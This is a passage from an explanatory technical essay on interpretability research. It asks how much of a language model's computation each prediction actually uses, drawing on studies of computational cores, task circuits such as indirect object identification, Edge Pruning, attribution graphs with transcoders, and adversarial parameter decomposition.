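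An MLP edge also represents far more arithmetic than an attention edge. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the MLP has four times as many neurons, applying the MLP once takes about 134 million multiplications. One attention edge takes about 256, once a head with 128 dimensions has prepared its vectors for each position. MLPs contain about two thirds of the weights in the layers, so the MLPs in the core alone would account for more than a fifth of the model's multiplications by the layers' weights.

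The fraction depends on the length of the text, so a percentage of edges means little unless the length is also given. The inputs in the study averaged 40 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. For the same model at that length, a 0.1 per cent core has 1,271 edges. About 254 of these are MLP edges, a sixth of the 1,551 MLP edges in the graph and half the share at 100 tokens.

This way of counting can also hide sparsity, because each MLP application is a single edge even if most of its neurons are inactive or unimportant on that token. The core could therefore include much computation that the prediction does not need. Ferrando and Voita note that MLPs generally rank above attention heads because their method splits attention into many parts and leaves each MLP whole. If the MLPs were also split, for example into neurons, the core might look quite different.

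### How much the core changes with the input

If every sentence had the same core, static pruning could remove much of the model without changing the top token. To see how similar the cores are, Kervadec and colleagues compared the components each one uses, such as a particular head or the MLP of a particular layer, ignoring token positions.

For random pairs of sentences, the number of components in both cores was about half the number in at least one. If the two cores are the same size, they share two thirds of their components, and the other third changes with the sentence. This overlap is about 20 standard deviations above what the researchers' random comparison would produce.

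In Qwen3-14B, the most frequently used fifth of the components accounted for 80 per cent of the core's edges. Some concentration results from how components are counted. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads but only 96 MLPs and residual connections, so if those 96 supply half of the core's edges, 9 per cent of the components account for half of the edges. A shared component can also do different things on different inputs, since a head can bring information from different words and an MLP can use different neurons.

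### Which predictions need more edges

Kervadec and colleagues compared inputs by calculating a density for each one, defined as the area under the curve of error against subgraph size. A straight line from an error of 1 down to 0 gives a density of 0.5. In the January preprint, densities varied widely between sentences, but most were near the middle of the range.

The two studies agree much better on which inputs are dense than on how dense they are:

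| Correlation of density with | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the same input in another model | mean 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.71, mean 0.52 |
| Entropy of the model's output | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.37, mean 0.22 |
| Frequency of the most likely token | not calculated | −0.45 to −0.22 |

The agreement between models is the most convincing of these results because it holds across models from different developers and under both selection rules. Something about the sentence must make the prediction easier or harder to reproduce.

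Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens, so it is high when the model is uncertain. The correlation is positive in every model but weak, since a value of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. It may also reflect how the test works more than how much computation the model does. When nearly all the probability is on one token, a subgraph can almost match the distribution by getting that token right, but it has to get many values right when the probability is spread over hundreds of tokens.

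It is also unclear what the May densities measure, because Kervadec and colleagues describe the size axis as logarithmic but print a formula that uses untransformed sizes. On a linear axis, the range below 1 per cent of the edges adds at most 0.01 to the area. The density would then mainly measure the refinement phase and barely reflect the size of the core.

Frequent tokens need fewer edges than rare ones. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible reason in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. To read off what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, they used a small linear map for each layer, trained by other researchers. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80 per cent of these early predictions. A model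 can predict "the" from its overall frequency, while a rare name depends on the context, so a small subgraph is more likely to get the common word right.

The January evidence on frequency comes from text that the models generated. Kervadec and colleagues gave them 660 short prompts, measured the density of every word in the continuations, and fitted a statistical model that predicts density from a word's frequency and position. Rarer words had higher densities, but when a word consisted of several tokens, the researchers used the highest density among them. Rare words tend to have more tokens, and the highest of several values is usually higher than a single one, so some of the effect could come from this choice. The May correlation avoids this problem because it is for single tokens.

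In the same analysis, density fell as the context grew in three of the five models and stayed roughly level in the other two. Density was always relatively high for the first words after the prompt. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that more context makes the next word easier to predict, and that text written by people is harder for a model to process than text it generated itself.

A lower density of needed edges does not necessarily mean less computation. Lengthening the input from 25 tokens to 50 multiplies the edges in a 32-layer, 32-head graph by 3.9, so even if the share of edges needed halved, the number needed would still nearly double.

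### What the late layers contribute

If the core is mostly in the early layers, the late ones should matter mainly for the details of the distribution. Csordás and colleagues reached a similar view by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on school arithmetic problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the outputs of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much.

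A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. So the late layers do little to prepare results that later positions will use. They mostly adjust the prediction at the current position, largely independently of each other.

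This fits the refinement phase well, but the main experiments used only ten problems, and one of the other models, Qwen 3 32B, behaved differently. Its early layers hardly built on each other's results from previous tokens, and its late layers contributed more than the early ones.

The adjustments also matter for ordinary text. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained two deep models and removed single layers. Removing one of the first few layers destroyed the model, raising perplexity above 10,000. Among the later layers, removing a deeper one did more damage. Perplexity depends on the exact probability the model gives the next token, which is the kind of detail a small core gets wrong. Removing a late layer can therefore do serious damage even if the layer has few edges in the core.

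It is hard to say where computation ends and refinement begins, because different measures put the boundary at different depths. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) applied three measures to the Qwen 2.5 family. The first identifies the layer where updates stop erasing the residual stream and begin to strengthen it. For Qwen2.5-14B on a test of everyday understanding, this layer came at 58 per cent of the model's depth. The KL divergence from the final prediction did not fall below half its maximum until 85 per cent. The model's top five tokens did not clearly resemble the final five until 96 per cent, so by this measure almost the whole model is needed to settle even the leading candidates.

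Neither Hu and colleagues nor Csordás and colleagues found that models use more of their depth on harder problems. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues controlled difficulty more closely in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They used short stories about families, each ending in a question about how two people are related, which takes between two and ten relationships to answer. In some of the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, and Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited.

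These results are compatible with the differences in density between inputs. A prediction can need more edges without needing more layers, for instance if it depends on more heads in the same layers or on more of the earlier words.

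## Circuits traced for chosen tasks and prompts

The subgraphs for Wikipedia sentences had to reproduce a whole probability distribution. Most published circuits have an easier job: they have to make one particular choice, on prompts of one type. Researchers usually find such a task circuit in four steps:

1. Write many prompts of the same form and pair each with a counterfactual, a copy with a small change that alters the right answer. "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is".
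2. Choose a metric, usually the difference between the logits of the two answers.
3. Give each unit an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the metric, and keep the units with the highest scores.
4. Ablate all the other units of that kind and measure how much of the metric remains, preferably on prompts that played no part in the selection.

### Choosing between two names

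The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification, the task of completing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards from the logits. At each step they replaced one head's output to a later component with its output on a sentence with other names, and checked whether the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell.

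The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference stayed within 13 per cent of its original value of 3.56.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 per cent. Its reported size is 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position, because a head counts only at the positions where the circuit uses it. The experiment also kept every MLP active. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in the layers, so the network that passed the test, with its 26 heads and all the MLPs, still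 had about 73 per cent of those weights.

### Pruning the connections of a larger model

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replaced the search through individual components with an optimisation. Every connection from a component j to a later component i gets a number z between 0 and 1, and component i receives

the sum over j of z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j,

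where y_j is the output of component j on the real prompt and ỹ_j its output on the counterfactual. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the z values, to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while pushing most of them to zero. Rounding each z to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit.

In CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, the method reduced 3,872,820 edges to 1,041 for a task on Boolean expressions, such as working out that "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" is false. Removing more than 99.97 per cent of the edges lowered accuracy only from 82 to 79.25 per cent. However, the circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 10 per cent of the prompts, so accuracy alone overstates how closely the two match. An edge here covers all token positions, so these percentages are not comparable with those for subgraphs that count each position separately.

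The size of a circuit also depends on how well the search method works, so a large circuit can be the result of a poor search. Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 examples of the name task to compare three methods on GPT-2 small, each of which removed about 96.6 per cent of the edges. The circuits' KL divergence from the full model was 3.47 for a fast estimate from gradients, 0.92 for a search that tests edges one at a time, and 0.25 for Edge Pruning.

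### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Many researchers have assumed that individual neurons are too entangled to form small circuits, so they have used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of prompts in which the verb must agree with its subject. The simplest prompts are like "The parents", while harder ones put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each set, they used 300 pairs of prompts to select the circuit's units and 40 other pairs to test it. They measured the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb.

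Averaged over the four sets, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons was enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, meaning that the circuit alone kept almost all of the logit difference and ablating the circuit removed almost all of that difference. Two changes made neurons about as sparse a basis as learned features.

The first was to count neurons using their activations just before the MLP's last matrix mixes them together. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which comes after that matrix. Arora and colleagues' switch to the earlier activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons natural units in a way that the output's dimensions are not.

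The second change was a better attribution score. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation v in small steps from its value on the counterfactual to its value on the real prompt. It averages the gradient of the metric over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in v. This takes several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. The replacement, called RelP, needs only one pass:

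score = (v on the real prompt − v on the counterfactual) × ∂m/∂v.

For this pass, the method treats attention weights, the scaling factors in normalisation and the curved part of the activation function as constants. A gated MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. If they are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its own gradient gives 6 twice, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product so that the scores add up to the actual output. The approximation affects only the choice of neurons, because the final test runs the original model.

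Arora and colleagues then repeated the selection without counterfactual prompts, measuring each activation relative to zero. Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units they tried, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients. The ranking also held with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. Because the method works without counterfactual prompts, it can be used on text for which nobody can write a matching one, although the test still scored only the choice between the two verb forms.

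Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the study counts each one separately at every token position. "The secretaries near the cars" has six positions, including a start marker, so the circuit's 200 neurons are about one in 14,000 of those counted this way. But the circuit includes only MLP neurons, and attention keeps running when the study ablates the rest of them. The verb depends on "secretaries", and only attention can carry that information to the last position, so the model also needs some attention heads that the figure of 200 leaves out.

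Connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to get above 80 per cent faithfulness.

### Why a contrast gives such small circuits

Choosing between "are" and "is" is a small part of predicting the next word. The model must also determine that a verb comes next, that the text is English and that the present tense fits. Both prompts in a pair require these computations, and the standard procedure hides them in three ways.

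In an example with invented numbers, neuron A signals that a verb is coming. Its activation is 5 on both prompts, and it adds 4 to the logits of both "are" and "is". Neuron B signals a plural subject. Its activation is 2 on the plural prompt and 0 on the singular one, and on the plural prompt it adds 1.5 to the logit of "are" and subtracts 1 from that of "is". A's score is zero because its activation is the same on both prompts. A also contributes nothing to the metric, because 4 − 4 = 0, while B contributes 2.5. Mean ablation sets A to its average activation, which is 5, so A still adds 4 to both logits after it is ablated.

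A circuit with only neuron B therefore gets a perfect score. If A were switched off, both logits would drop by 4, and the odds of "are" against any word other than "is" would fall by a factor of about 55. The model might then predict something that isn't a verb, but the logit difference would stay the same.

The name task has the same gap. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49 per cent, so about half the probability goes to other tokens, and almost all of that half has no effect on the metric. Wang and colleagues also computed the ablation averages separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. The resulting circuit is therefore only the part of the computation that differs between two prompts.

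### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that explains the output on one prompt and needs no counterfactual. It first replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using features that are seldom active. Their version is called a cross-layer transcoder, because a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x for the residual stream at layer l, the transcoder computes

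a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc x(l)),

estimated MLP output at layer l = the sum over layers k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) a(k).

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty on active features.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
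| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a token in either model. This is not good evidence of how little of the model each token uses, because the researchers chose the number of features and trained the transcoder to keep most of them off.

A better test is to run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. In the 18-layer model, the most likely token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Small errors in early layers change the input to later ones and build up.

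To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the transcoder. They keep the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors for that prompt, and add an error node at each layer and position to supply the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but it would do so even if the features were useless, because the error nodes would then supply the whole MLP output.

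With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum over earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each term is the source's activation times a fixed weight, and forms an edge of the attribution graph. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, the main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from those features to the output.

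Two scores measure how much of a graph rests on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter, since it counts only influence that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt. On one example prompt, a graph built with cross-layer features had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Losses compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from error nodes, 64 per cent of the influence remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four. Cross-layer features shorten the paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 on another example.

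Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. The default setting typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give the results at four settings:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
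| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Influence is concentrated in a few nodes. The first 27 account for more than half of the explanation, and the last 99 add only 4 points.

A graph describes the corrected replacement, and the original model may work differently. When the researchers switched off features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. This supports individual links fairly well. The evidence for longer chains is weaker, because the effects of a disturbance in the replacement diverge from those in the original over several layers.

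### What the graphs miss

About 25 per cent of prompts yield a satisfying insight, according to a second-hand summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. Published examples are therefore not a random sample. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention was not central to the computation, because the graphs take attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because the token "B" appears next to the correct answer. It does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because attention did that part. For a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, and the origin of the refusal could not be traced.

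Inactive features can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and other features suppress them when the question is about someone well known. The answer depends on the suppressed features being off, just as the zeros of h₃ and h₄ in the four-neuron network indicated that v was absent. A graph of active features leaves these inactive features out.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of the compute. This measure is called pretraining compute recovered. Because loss falls slowly with compute, a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. If the reducible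 loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a 90 per cent cut in compute raises it by only 12 per cent. But the loss covers the whole task of predicting text, so the result shows that the 16 million features missed much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model, even though the rest of the network was intact.

Later work uses transcoders, whose features must imitate the computation of an MLP, whereas an autoencoder's features only reconstruct a vector. Anthropic's 50 per cent match is not comparable with the GPT-4 figure, because it comes from a far smaller model with all its MLPs replaced and counts only the top token. In a joint study by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that training the whole replacement model further brought its output distribution closer to the original model's but did not improve the replacement score, so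 closer outputs do not guarantee that more of the computation has been explained.

According to that study, other groups have rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and work on larger models is ongoing. The study also reports that error nodes are often too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

In 2026, Arora and colleagues traced neurons directly in the 8-billion-weight Llama, which avoids error nodes. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of its top five tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these with clear descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital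 to the state. These neurons clearly influence the answer, but the experiment does not show that the 23, or even the 257, are sufficient to produce it.

### How circuits change with the prompt

A circuit found on one kind of prompt may not cover a slightly different kind. Wang and colleagues used their account of the name circuit to write prompts in which both names appear twice. They added a middle sentence that repeats the name of the person who will receive the object, such as one about Mary having a good day. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Some of the circuit's heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour the original analysis did not cover.

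Bhaskar and colleagues compared two ways of asking CodeLlama the same Boolean questions. One prompt gave an instruction and the other gave three worked examples. The table shows the accuracy of each circuit with both prompts:

| Circuit | Edges | Instruction | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
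| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 is strong evidence of a common mechanism. But each circuit loses accuracy on the other prompt. Combining the two circuits gives 1,852 edges, 78 per cent more than the instruction circuit alone, even though the task and the possible answers are the same for both prompts.

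Using more templates also makes the search harder. On the name task, simple search methods did nearly as well as Edge Pruning with a single template. With 30 templates they fell well behind, and at high sparsity one method's circuits matched the model less well than a random choice between the two names would. A circuit that looks simple on one template may look that way partly because of the template.

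The circuits a model uses to predict two consecutive tokens can have no edges in common. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found two such circuits, both accurate, by applying a modified version of Edge Pruning to a small transformer. This transformer was trained only to minimise squared error, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Learned features are often more specific than the concepts researchers want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. But Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, cites Anthropic's finding that similar circuits process the same prompt in three languages.

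When the 18-layer model adds two-digit numbers, 2,931 features are prominent, about 33 times as many as are active on an average token. A graph for a single sum shows only the features needed for that sum. Lindsey and colleagues compare such a graph to an execution trace, which records one run of a program without giving the general algorithm. This fits the idea that a task has many parts and each prompt uses only a few of them.

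But some of the variety may come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as the transcoder grew, probably because a larger transcoder splits one concept into several narrow features. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas transcoders represent addition as a table of separate cases. If the helix is the better description, one mechanism that works for every sum appears in the graphs as hundreds of features, each used for only a few sums.

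## Splitting the weights into parts that are rarely needed

A transcoder is a separate network with its own parts, so it can turn one mechanism of the original model into hundreds of features. Parameter decomposition instead writes the original model's weights as a sum of parts, which are trained so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any given input. A part can span several neurons and attention heads, which makes this method the most direct test so far of whether a model consists of many circuits, each of which it rarely uses.

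The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix, UVᵀ, made from two vectors U and V. It computes the dot product of its input with V and outputs that multiple of U. The two skills that shared the dimensions x = s + t and y = s − t show why this is useful. Deleting either dimension damaged both skills. But the matrix that recovers s and t from x and y is a sum of two rank-one matrices (semicolons separate the rows):

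[½ ½; ½ −½] = [½ ½; 0 0] + [0 0; ½ −½]

If only s is present, x and y are equal, so the matrix [0 0; ½ −½] maps them to zero. Removing this matrix from the weights then doesn't change the output, although both dimensions are in use.

### From toy models to a language model

In a trained network nobody knows the parts in advance, so a method has to learn them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues set three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple, meaning it has low rank and involves few layers. Their attribution-based method used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output on an input. It then ran the network with only the k parts that contributed most, and trained those parts to reproduce the original output.

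The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. The first stores more features than it has dimensions, the second is the disputed model that appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. But each part had as many numbers as the whole network has weights, so splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would require storing 280 billion numbers. The researchers also had to choose k, the number of parts used for each input, which is the quantity we want to measure.

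*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) removed both obstacles. It splits each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which need far less memory. Small networks learn to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input, so nobody has to choose k. During training, the method multiplies unimportant subcomponents by random numbers to check that the output does not depend on them. It recovered the mechanisms of all three earlier toy models and of two harder ones that the attribution-based method could not handle: a superposition model with an extra matrix in the middle, and a deeper version of the model with functions spread over several layers.

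Another method, local loss landscape decomposition, uses gradients to search for directions in weight space. The goal is that, for any one input, a few of these directions account for how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

Toy models show that a method can find separate mechanisms where they exist. To find out whether a language model has any, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Random removals were too weak a check at that scale. When the decomposition was trained with them alone, a deliberate search could still find removals that left the output further from the original than a random output would be. They therefore built such a search into the training and called the new method adversarial parameter decomposition.

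### Masks and losses

The method writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ,

where the sum covers all subcomponents c of the matrix, and Δ is whatever they leave out. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for circuits in superposition. At every token position, a second network reads the original model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

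m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1.

The mask on a subcomponent can take any value from the subcomponent's importance to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0.4 can have a mask as low as 0.4. The importance of Δ is 0 by definition. The masked model should give the same output as the original for all values of r.

The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

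| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output when r is random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when a search picks r to make it as large as possible | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g^p over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
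| Size of Δ | The squared entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance term gradually comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

The frequency term is included because a rank-one matrix can still perform two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent had one function when its input pointed along V and another when it pointed the opposite way. In the ping pong construction, the pieces of eight circuits can add up to a single rank-one matrix. The importance term doesn't favor separating them, since one subcomponent that matters at 1,000 positions adds the same penalty as two that matter at 500 each. The frequency term multiplies the number of positions n by log₂(1 + n), which gives about 9,970 for the single subcomponent and 8,970 in total for the two, so splitting lowers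 the penalty.

### Why every combination of unneeded parts must be removable

Most ablation experiments remove all the supposedly unneeded units at once. Adversarial decomposition is much stricter, because the output must stay the same no matter which of those units one removes or how far one turns each of them down. For example, suppose a word has a logit of 2, and subcomponents A and B add 5 and −5 to it.

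| Mask of A | Mask of B | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |

Removing A and B together produces no change, so we would conclude from that experiment that the model needs neither. Under the stricter rule both are important, because the logit depends on each of them as long as the other is present. Random masks detect the problem but understate it. If both masks are uniformly random, the average error is about 1.7, while searching for the worst case gives an error of 5.

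Without this rule, one could make the number of parts per input as small as one likes. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one part for every input in the dataset. Each part is a set of weights that happens to give the right output for its own input, and has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more part, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the parts sum to the original weights. Each input then needs only one part to reproduce the output perfectly, but the parts are only a lookup table of the data and reveal nothing about how the network works. The stricter rule excludes this decomposition because turning on the parts that belong to other inputs would ruin the output.

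The splitting of features in larger transcoders is a milder form of the same problem. The decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents when the researchers gave it anywhere from half to four times the usual number, while transcoders used nearly all their features. In a small transcoder with a separate dictionary for each layer, 57 per cent of features had more than one close match in a version eight times as large, compared with 2.7 per cent for subcomponents.

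But the rule can also be too strict. In the theoretical constructions for superposition, the noise from inactive circuits stays small only because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Suppose that 10,000 inactive circuits each contribute 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but a search that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 5. Under the strict rule, all of these circuits would be important on every input, although the network hardly depends on any of them.

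Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect when they test a decomposition by making the search use the same value of r for a subcomponent throughout a batch. The search then has to find faults that affect many texts and cannot tune its removals to the noise in one. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be.

### Two per cent of the subcomponents

The language model they decomposed has only four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the table that encodes the vocabulary. Its 24 weight matrices could have had up to 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At an average token position, 205 had an importance above zero, or 2.1 per cent of the live ones. That is between eight and nine per matrix, compared with the 768 dimensions on each matrix's shorter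 side.

The last layer accounted for 92 of the 205 and the second layer for 19. The cores that Kervadec and colleagues found were mainly in early layers, but those cores only had to recover the most likely token, while the decomposition has to match the whole distribution. Results from a four-layer model are also weak evidence about which layers matter most in a 40-layer model.

Some subcomponents are important at almost every position, even though the average is 2.1 per cent. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the attention query matrix was important at 96.7 per cent of positions, and one of the key matrix at 99.8 per cent. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Every query and key subcomponent in that layer was spread across more than one head, so counting heads would not have revealed these parts.

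The share is about the same when measured in weights. A subcomponent of an attention matrix consists of two vectors of 768 numbers, 1,536 in all, and one of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 subcomponents therefore contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, depending on the mix, which is 1.1 to 2.8 per cent of the 28 million original weights. This saving comes from rewriting the matrices. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix usually changes all 2.4 million of the matrix's entries a little, so 97 per cent of the original weights could not simply be set to zero.

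The share also grows quickly with the number of tokens. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that two very similar three-token prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", together activate 1,708 subcomponents of this decomposition, or 17 per cent of the live ones.

### What it costs to keep only the important parts

Bushnaq and colleagues take it for granted that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. With a heavy enough penalty on importance, their method would probably mark only a few parts as important in any network. The evidence therefore depends on how well the chosen parts reproduce the model. The table gives the loss on new text, together with the pretraining compute recovered:

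| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, with the rest at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

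The figure of 205 counts every subcomponent with an importance above 0, so the corresponding loss is 2.94. With only those subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. On geometric average, it gives the correct token a probability about a fifth lower than the fully trained original does. So 2.1 per cent of the subcomponents account for most, but not all, of what the model does at a position.

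The "unimportant" subcomponents do seem to contribute something, because the loss is 0.10 lower when they are partly on, at random strengths, than when they are all off. One reason may be that training never specifically included the case where they are all off. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have made the result in that case almost perfect by adding it to the objective, but that this would not have shown that the subcomponents captured more of the real computation.

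They compare their result favourably with the GPT-4 autoencoder, which recovered about 10 per cent of the compute when it replaced a single layer. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because it assumes that training was similarly efficient for both models.

The number 205 also depends partly on the weight chosen for the importance term. A larger weight would have produced fewer important subcomponents and a higher loss. The researchers suggest that future versions should predict a range of descriptions for each input, from a rough one with few parts to an accurate one with many.

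Worst-case removals do far more damage than random ones. The researchers measured the KL divergence from the original model while a search adjusted the strength of the unimportant subcomponents for a given number of steps:

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that. Some of its divergence may be harmless noise from superposition, added up in the worst possible way. But the search had to use the same settings across 128 sequences, which should have prevented it from exploiting the noise in any one of them, and Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible. They also argue that the failure matters in practice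 only if someone is likely to make such a removal while studying or editing the model.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLPs. For a given number of active parts, the loss rose less with the decomposition than with the transcoders. The result was the same whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or the total number of weights in the active parts.

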